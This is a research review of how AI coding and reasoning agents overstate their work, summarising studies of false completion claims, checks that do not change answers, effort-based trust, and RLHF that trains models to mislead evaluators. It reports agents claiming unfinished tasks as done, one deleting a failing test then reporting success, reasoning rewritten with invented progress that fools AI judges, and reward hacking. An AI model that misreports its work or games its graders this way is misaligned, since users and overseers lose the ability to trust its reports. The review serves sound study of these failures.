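Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long corrections raise the averages considerably. The recorded time excludes the gaps before each user reply, so it misses most of the time users spent reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The effect of false claims that nobody caught is unknown, but someone may have built on them later.

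### Why other studies report lower rates

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used much of the same SWE-chat data and found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. The analysis comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that makes tools for studying AI agents, and the rate in the lab's own sessions was 0.1%. To count as severe, the behaviour had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Yang and colleagues would count a miscounted to-do list, which Zhang's test would almost certainly exclude. Both rates can therefore be right, but a programmer can't tell from either one alone how often a report contains a falsehood that matters.

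Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting, mostly premature claims of success, accounted for 22.58% of these episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the programmer wanted.

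The 22.58% figure amounts to about 3,640 episodes and is not a share of sessions. These episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions, and in fewer if any session had more than one. However, the count includes a false report only if the programmer noticed it and said so. Agents fixed the problem without pushback in only about 3% of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Problems of all kinds became less frequent, however, so the growing share does not necessarily mean more false reports. When they analysed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions became more common over time and have a higher share of false reports than code-editor sessions (26.66% compared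 with 20.36%), which may explain part of the overall rise.

These three studies are not fully independent. All three use SWE-chat, though Tang and colleagues took most of their sessions from another source. Yang and colleagues also started from Tang's labels to find their 339 claims. The programmers all allowed their logs to be made public, and many were early adopters, so rates may differ in private company projects.

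None of this evidence shows that agents intend to deceive. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. It might have omitted the removal to look successful, or because it considered one test too minor to mention. The log is consistent with both explanations. The section on training discusses why models might learn to leave out such facts.

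### What AI companies report about their own models

According to Nolan, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist.

Companies now measure such behaviour in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its card for Fable 5 both include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

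The card for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, a more restricted model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about that card, describes a review of 886 sessions of everyday use inside Anthropic that identified six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Mythos 5 is very capable, so greater ability alone does not seem to remove these failures of diligence. Smyth and colleagues likewise found that, within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about an incomplete review.

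The same card gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of its coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the card. If the test is sound, this is a very large improvement. However, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its runs on OverclaimBench. The results do not contradict each other, because the two tests measure different things, but a buyer who saw only the 4.6% would badly underestimate how often the model overstates a long file review.

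## AI checks that are carried out but do not improve the result

An agent can describe its checks truthfully and still be no more likely to be right. The coding agent that uploaded its work to the wrong copy of a project did pass 225 tests, but those tests would have passed wherever it put the files.

A check is discriminating if a wrong answer would have changed its result. Suppose a function should add 20% tax to a price, but the programmer makes it add a flat $20. A test that enters $100 and expects $120 passes on both the correct code and the broken code. A test that enters $50 and expects $60 passes only on the correct code, because the broken code returns $70. Ten more tests at $100 would make the test report look more thorough without making it more informative.

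A check can catch some errors and miss others. The $100 test would catch code that added 2% instead of 20%, while a test that only requires the function to return a number would miss both mistakes. An agent that writes its own tests can also build the same misreading of the task into the code and the test. If it copies the code's output into the test as the expected result, the code will pass whether or not it is correct. Programmers can measure how well a set of tests detects faults by putting small ones into working code and counting how many make a test fail.

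A pass on a nondiscriminating test has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the reviews that Rae and Alexander call probatively blind.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. The working often contains remarks such as "wait, let me check", which look like signs of care.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to mark each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes)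 but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A check can be useful even if it confirms most first answers. If 85% of first answers are right, even a perfect check will confirm 85% of them. The share of wrong answers it catches matters more. One of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, finished with 84.7% of its answers correct. If reflection added between 1.4 and 3.5 points to that score, it corrected a net 8% to 19% or so of the wrong first answers.

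In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied checks within a model's working. They used GPT-5 to separate rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from rethinks, which try a new approach. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. However, about 30% of the roughly 10,000 rechecks they gathered from older competition problems for a later experiment had corrected something. The share of useful checks therefore seems to depend a good deal on the problems and on how researchers pick out the checks.

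### What happens without the checks

Removing the checks is a more direct test of whether they matter, and researchers have tried several ways of doing it.

| Intervention | Source | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer | Kang and colleagues | 30% | −3.8 |
| Decide for each question when to stop | Kang and colleagues | 25% | −2.9 |
| Interrupt every recheck | Long and colleagues | 11% to 13% | −1.4 to −2.5 |
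| Interrupt only rechecks of a kind that rarely helped before | Long and colleagues | 8% to 9% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| Block words such as "wait" and "check" | Wang and colleagues | 13% to 31% | about −2 to +6 |

Long and colleagues trained a small program to interrupt rechecks by recognising the sentences that begin them. When it recognised one, it inserted a sentence into the model's working to the effect that the result needed no further checking, and the model usually moved on. In the selective version, the program first looked up the 30 most similar past rechecks and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary.

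Interrupting every recheck made all three models less accurate on average, so some of the checks did improve the results. Without the interruptions, the models wrote about 12% to 15% more text and made 7% to 9% fewer errors. The extra text is reasonable if a wrong answer has serious consequences. The selective method kept nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, which suggests that a minority of the checks produce most of it.

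Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, almost entirely prevented models from producing a list of words that includes "wait", "however", "check" and "verify". On mathematics problems the solutions became shorter and accuracy changed little, apart from gains of 4 to 6 points for two of the models on the easiest set. Some of the smaller changes could be chance. Each model took the 30-question AIME exam five times, so a change of 2 points on it is only three answers out of 150. Accuracy fell more on visual problems, where the model Kimi-VL dropped from 34.75% to 27.5% on one set.

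Blocking words such as "wait" doesn't necessarily stop the model from checking its work. In one example, it still rejected an invalid solution to an equation without writing "wait". The experiment is therefore better evidence that announcing a check is unnecessary than that checking is.

### Checks that have no effect on the answer

A model can also write out a correct check and then give an answer that does not use it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step of the working affects the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. The second measurement helps identify steps that matter but look redundant because the earlier working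 contains the same information.

They call a step decorative if this average is very small, usually below 0.005, or half a percentage point. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B fell below this threshold. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of the model's own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of all steps largely preserved accuracy.

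In some cases, a decorative check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer based on an earlier error. Zhao and colleagues corrected up to about 51% of those answers by changing the model's internal activity so that it relied more on the check.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. They found that the models often kept writing out deliberation after that point. In 314 solutions containing such text, the answer never changed while the model was writing that text. This is nearly true by definition, because they identified the text by the lack of change in their estimate. In a more convincing test, they replaced the text with other text, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance variation.

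Checks that lead to an explicit correction are much more valuable. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of models' written reasoning, found that such corrections raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. This suggests that corrections tend to help, but the figure covers only checks that led to one, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Training a model to check more

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, tried to make a model check its beliefs more often. They had a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The model writes short programs to examine the game and choose its moves, and can compare any rule it proposes with the record of the game so far.

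Few of the model's replies included checks, so Aioanei and colleagues asked it to rewrite 832 replies to add them. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the 736 rewrites that passed an automatic filter. The original and fine-tuned models each played 30 new games once, with 48 minutes per game.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules checked against the record | 12 of 68 (18%) | 559 of 678 (82%) |
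| Surprises followed by a test of possible explanations | 4 of 75 (5%) | 42 of 597 (7%) |
| Median tokens per reply | 378 | 1,370 |
| Median replies per game | 39 | 94 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The model that checked its rules much more often completed 61% fewer levels than the other, so an assessor who judged them by how often they checked would have preferred the less successful model.

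Aioanei and colleagues point out that the result does not show that checking caused the decline. The fine-tuned model also wrote longer replies, stated ten times as many rules and changed in other ways, and any of these changes could have hurt its play. Each game was attempted only once, so luck could also have affected the result. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no opportunity to learn when checking was worthwhile.

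The time and space that written checks take up are still a plausible part of the explanation. The fine-tuned model's typical reply was 3.6 times as long as the original model's, and writing checks leaves less time for playing. Longer replies also fill up the conversation faster, and the software cuts it in half when it gets too long. In six of the 109 failed plays that the team examined, the main problem was that this cut made the model lose a rule it had already worked out. The difference in the number of replies is harder to interpret, because the original model won most of its games and presumably stopped early when it did.

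The 82% figure also does not show that the checks could have revealed a mistake. In one game, a model took completing a level as proof that its rules for pouring in every direction were correct. But its winning plan never poured left, so it would have completed the level even if its rule for pouring left had been wrong.

Even with a complete record, judgments of how often a model tests its rules can differ. AI readers with access to the games' source code examined 50 plays in which the model got stuck. They judged that the model had properly tested its rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and not tested it in 14. When 32 of these plays were read a second time, 21 were judged to include a proper test, up from eight of the same 32 in the first reading. Announced tests, such as "let me test", and simulations that reproduced past events got more credit in the second reading.

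### Advice to check, or the missing fact

Aioanei and colleagues also tested help that needed no retraining. They returned to five points where the model had gone wrong and sampled new replies in batches of 16. They gave the model the original request, five added sentences advising it to check, or a computed note stating the fact it had missed. A reply counted as a match if its next step agreed with the one taken at that point in a successful play.

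| Error | No help | Advice to check | Missing fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed that a control changes the object | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| Missed that a click places the piece | 47% | 19% | 94% |
| Copied one cell wrongly | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| Read a printed pattern as a match | 15% | 6% | 69% |
| Missed a move that a successful play made | 9% | 13% | 25% |

Advice did no better than no help in four of the five cases, and the small gain in the fifth could easily be due to chance. In most of the serious errors that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the evidence was already in the model's output. Telling the model to look again did not lead it to the mistake, but it could often use the correct fact once it had that fact.

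However, a better next step did not reliably lead to a better game. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other aids and ran 975 games with the package and 975 without it. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence that verification helps

The strongest agents on real scientific requests do tend to check more. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same tools and one attempt at each of 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent made by the researchers' employer. Three AI judges then opened the files from each run and scored the work out of 10.

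Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in whether they check a source, whether their claims match the files they wrote, and whether they admit any mismatch. Source checking is the easiest of these to measure because the models had a specific tool for it.

| Model | Average score | Runs that used the source-checking tool | Assessments marked as overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
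| GPT-5.6-sol | 8.04 | 34% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 30% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7.46 | 10% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 10% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 1% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.84 | 0% | 68.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 4.27 | 1% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.86 | 0% | 44.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.78 | 0% | 27.3% |

The four highest-scoring models were also the only ones that used the tool in more than 1% of their runs. But even GPT-5.6-sol used it in only about a third of runs, so tool use can't explain most of that model's lead.

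Brueckner and colleagues also counted "verification actions" in the transcripts, without using the judges. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 per run and Gemma 4 averaged 0.58, and models with higher counts generally scored higher. They recommend the count to developers as an easily computed measure to use in training. But they don't define a verification action, so nobody can tell whether the actions were discriminating or whether a model could inflate the count with trivial ones.

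Opus 5 also did far more work of every kind than Gemma, writing 70.2 kilobytes of code per run compared with Gemma's 3.0. Per kilobyte of code, it verified only about 1.8 times as often as Gemma. A capable model may do more of everything, including checking. Brueckner and colleagues found a similar pattern with the number of turns in a run. Higher-scoring models tended to take more turns, but for seven of the nine models, longer runs scored worse than the same model's shorter ones, probably because a long run often meant that the agent was stuck. These results are consistent with those of Aioanei and colleagues, in which a single model checked more and achieved less.

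Verification was also a poor predictor of honesty. GPT-5.6-luna and Kimi K3 used the source-checking tool equally often, but the judges marked Kimi for overclaiming three times as often. The judges counted any final answer that overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work as overclaiming, even if it did not contradict the transcript. They often disagreed. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%. One of the judges, GPT-5.6-sol, rated its own work noticeably more generously than that of other models.

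The same model had the lowest overclaiming rate on K-Bench but was among the worst at admitting gaps on OverclaimBench, which uses different tasks and defines overclaiming differently.

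## Why assessors give credit for visible effort

An agent can get credit for checks that don't improve the result, whether or not the work is correct, because assessors make two errors. People tend to value work more when they can see effort behind it, and AI judges often believe what an agent writes about its own progress.

### The effort heuristic

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge the quality of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested it in three experiments in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) by varying how long people were told the same piece of work had taken. Readers rated a poem as better, and worth more money, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than four. People who compared two paintings by the same artist tended to prefer whichever one they thought had taken 26 hours rather than four. Self-described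 art experts relied on effort about as much as everyone else.

The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. People rated a piece higher if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it instead of 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was low-resolution. They seem to have relied on effort most when they couldn't see the work clearly. Most people who read an audit report can't see the work clearly either.

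These results have held up only partly. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to repeat the first two experiments. They found the effect again for the paintings, but for the poem their first attempt failed and a revised one gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, had already found that whether people took effort as a sign of quality depended on whether they had been exposed to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

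*The Effort Heuristic* concerns other people's effort, but people also overrate work they put effort into themselves. In one experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan, and one group put in more effort than the other. The high-effort group rated their own slogans 4.84 on average and the low-effort group rated theirs 3.95, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Independent judges rated the two sets almost equally, at 2.54 and 2.48. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few writers.

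### Watching a website work

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied a commercial version of the same tendency. They copied the interface of a popular travel website, asked 266 people to search for a flight, and made most of them wait between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone then got the same flights. People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. The difference is about half a standard deviation.

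In a second experiment, 118 people each used two competing sites that returned the same flights at the same prices, one instantly and the other after a wait.

| Wait on the slower site | Preferred it when it showed its search | Preferred it when it showed only a bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Someone who uses a single travel site can't tell whether it has missed a cheaper flight, so a visible search is some evidence of thoroughness. The people in the second experiment could also see a competitor's identical results, which makes their preference for the site that showed its search harder to defend. They might have expected that site to do better next time.

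Buell and Norton then varied how much work the site did by having it search either three sites or 36. Its best result was the same in both cases. Showing the search raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89, but the number of sites searched had no statistically significant effect.

In another experiment, some people read a list of roughly 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. On average, they guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, while people who had watched the search guessed 28. But those who had watched rated the service higher, at 5.13 compared with 4.49. Seeing the work happen apparently mattered more than believing there was a lot of it. Buell and Norton think people feel grateful to a company that seems to work hard for them. Their main evidence is a statistical model of the survey answers, which cannot rule out that people who liked the service for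 other reasons also felt more grateful.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Language models can make their work visible by explaining an answer or showing the reasoning that preceded it. There was evidence before reasoning models became common that presentation affects how people judge model-written text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that people noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. This also matters for training, because companies train models on ratings from people like these.

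In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. In each of 40 rounds, a participant decided whether to hire a candidate, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw brief reasoning and a third saw a longer version. In the last 20 rounds, participants also knew the candidate's rating for personality fit, which counted more than any other factor. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

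People still deferred to the AI more when they saw its reasoning. In the last 20 rounds, their final decisions agreed with its recommendation 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with longer reasoning. They overrode the AI nearly a fifth less often when they could read its reasoning, but the extra length made almost no difference. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

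It is less clear how much harm the displayed reasoning did. Knowing the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, 16.2 points in the group that saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points in the group that saw longer reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. But they also say it made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when neither the participants nor the AI had the rating, so the smaller improvements may be partly due to a higher starting point.

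*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25. They judged answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

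| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily explain both that increase and the lower figure for arguments on both sides.

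People were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. In 83% of cases, they rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding this, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They rated R1's actual reasoning as helpful in 56.5% of cases. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. So people can learn something from bad reasoning, but reasoning that seems good may make them too trusting.

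*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found that people can partly tell good advice from bad. When an AI's suggestion differed from their first choice, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. This gap probably overstates their ability a little, because a differing suggestion could be right only when their first choice was wrong, and they may already have been less sure of those choices.

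In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's reasoning, which contained deliberate flaws. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed noticed fewer flaws. They may have read less carefully because they agreed, or they may have agreed because they missed the flaws.

Citations seem to be more useful than explanations, perhaps because a reader can open them. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But sources don't solve the problem. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding, and they did not always place more trust in the objectively better answer.

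### AI judges and invented progress

Companies and researchers often use AI judges to grade agents on tasks that no automatic test can score. The judge usually sees the agent's written reasoning along with its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether the reasoning alone can change the verdict. It used nine models as judges and 800 recorded attempts at 659 web tasks, such as shopping or booking a hotel. A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning while every action and screenshot stayed the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the text.

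Two of the five kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. The other three added misleading content, by inventing progress, blaming problems on the website or quietly redefining the task.

Invented progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed as judges. GPT-4o passed about 29% of the failures with the original text and about 56% after the rewrite. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" appears to be this kind of increase relative to the starting rate. The confident style typically added 5 to 10 points, and the slow and careful style had a comparatively small effect.

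In one attempt, the agent had to find a hotel package starting on 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, detected the error when given the agent's original reasoning. When given rewritten reasoning in which the agent had selected the 30th, Gemini passed the attempt, although the record still showed a click on the 31st.

False claims of achievement therefore swayed these judges more than a careful tone did. This error differs from the effort heuristic. Someone who admires a poem because it took 18 hours may be giving too much weight to a true fact, whereas these judges accepted false statements that they could have checked against the screenshots. An agent is likely to gain more by overclaiming than by appearing deliberate. The judges also sometimes rewarded effort, treating partial progress as a completed task when the text described the work as systematic or thorough.

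The experiment may underestimate the effect of a careful tone. In the example the paper prints, the agent's original reasoning already went through the task step by step, so the rewrite could not make it sound much more careful. Comparing careful reasoning with hasty reasoning would be a stronger test.

A smaller experiment varied how the agent itself wrote. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks, one told to report problems faithfully and the other told to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often. The judges gave the confident agent success rates 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points above its true rate. Some of this gap would probably exist without the confident tone, because judges also pass failed attempts that an agent describes honestly.

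The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The rewrites were less effective on models that were better at interpreting images, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. But trouble with images was only part of the problem, because invented progress still raised GPT-4o's rate of false passes by 17.5 points when it received written captions instead of screenshots. Judges with similar accuracy on the original text also differed considerably in how easily the rewrites misled them.

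### What a warning costs

An obvious remedy is to warn the judge that the agent's reasoning may be unreliable and tell it to rely on the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* measured how much invented progress raised the rate of false passes with and without such a warning.

| Judge | Increase without a warning | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
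| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning helped all four judges, but least where the problem was worst. Giving the judge a list of key points a successful attempt had to meet also reduced the effect, but less consistently.

Extra computation reduced the effect of confident text on GPT-4o more than the effect of invented progress. When the verdict was a majority vote of four judgments, confident text raised the rate of false passes by about 23% in relative terms, compared with about 15% for 32 judgments. For invented progress, the increase fell only from about 93% to 84%. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes nearly every time. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason substantially reduced both effects but eliminated neither.

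With strong warnings, or with the agent's reasoning removed, the rewrites overturned up to 30% to 40% fewer verdicts, but judges also recognised 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the real successes. For o4-mini, removing honest reasoning alone lowered recognition by up to 13 points, probably because it is hard to understand an agent's actions without knowing what it was trying to do.

*Gaming the Judge* concludes that the protections mainly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling success from failure. Suppose a judge passes 80% of successes and 56% of failures, and after a warning it passes 65% of successes and 45% of failures. It now passes fewer failures but also rejects more successes, and a pass is no stronger evidence of success than before, because its likelihood ratio is still about 1.4.

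### When effort is a reasonable cue

Treating effort as a sign of quality is often sensible. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* argues that, other things being equal, paintings and books that took longer to make are usually better, though inspiration occasionally produces good work quickly. Effort also had a stronger effect when the pictures of armour were low-resolution, as one would expect if assessors rationally rely more on indirect evidence when the direct evidence is poor. Judges recognised fewer of the agent's successes when they could no longer see its reasoning, which shows that an honest account of the work is informative too.

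Assessors go wrong when they keep trusting a sign of effort after it has become easy to produce. Employers on Freelancer.com were right to value tailored proposals until language models could write them. A page of careful reasoning from a human colleague shows that someone spent time on the problem. A model can produce the same page in seconds, so the reader has to judge whether the reasoning is correct and can't give it much credit just for being there.

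Assessors are more likely to notice such a change if they find out how the work turned out. Employers on Freelancer.com could see whether a job was finished, which probably helped them adjust. Chen and colleagues' participants received no feedback between rounds, so they had no way to learn that they were deferring too much. A manager who gets an agent's one-page brief on 200 files and never opens them may not find out whether the brief is right.

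## Whether training on approval teaches AI to display rigor

A manager who approves an agent's brief without opening the files has misjudged one brief, but if a company trains its model on many such approvals, the misjudgements can also change how the model writes later briefs. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever has scored well, even if it only looked right.

### How training could favour the display

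Suppose an agent finishes 30% of the file reviews it attempts. A grader who sees only the final report approves 80% of the reports that claim a full review and 50% of those that admit a gap. An agent that reports honestly gets approval 59% of the time, while one that always claims a full review gets it 80% of the time. Training will favour the second agent, although it reviews no more files than the first. Once an agent always claims a full review, training also stops encouraging it to do the work, because finishing a review no longer raises its chance of approval.

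The argument works only if the training reward misses the same errors as the grader and the false claim is easier to produce than a finished review. The model must also make such claims occasionally to begin with, because training can reinforce only what the model already does.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish correctness, human approval and the training reward. Correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it usually takes experts with plenty of time. Human approval is the verdict of evaluators who have only a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic score that is easier to obtain than either, and it typically comes from a model that predicts human approval.

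Training raises this last score directly, and the other two may or may not rise with it. If the score has a flaw that people don't share, the damage is usually obvious. For example, one earlier model trained on a simple automatic measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries. A flaw that people share is harder to notice, because they will approve of the bad output too.

The blind spot depends on where the reward comes from.

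| Source of reward | What it usually depends on | What it could reward by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their reaction to an answer, often before they have used it | Agreement, or a confident "done" |
| Paid annotators | A few minutes' reading | A persuasive argument for a wrong answer |
| AI judges | The text of the answer, often marked against a rubric | A statement that the answer meets the rubric |
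| Automatic tests | Whether the output passes particular tests | Code that passes those tests and fails others |

### Persuading evaluators who are short of time

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two small models that are now several generations old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

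The training reward for the questions came from a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train such a model for the programs, so they imitated the evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

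| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these cases. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs, so approval became weaker evidence that an output was correct. With the reward model built for the task, evaluators were at most 2.4 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one before training, and at most 1.5 times as likely afterwards. These upper limits assume that evaluators approved every right answer.

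After training, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

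Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. These models gave correct outputs more often, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs persuasive.

### Problems with the question-answering result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the code of the experiment, which they had set out to build on. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of the examples the model no longer had enough information to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When the critics repeated the original training, the trained model gave the same letter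 as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened passages and the blind reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full text seems to account for most of the improvement.

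The critics say that reward hacking had already disappeared in this last version, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. Accuracy that starts at about 50% on a choice between two answers has little room to fall. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still close to what Wen and colleagues described.

The critics corrected only one of the two question-answering experiments, and they didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't rerun that experiment with corrections. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They object that this experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training, which seems right for the question-answering results.

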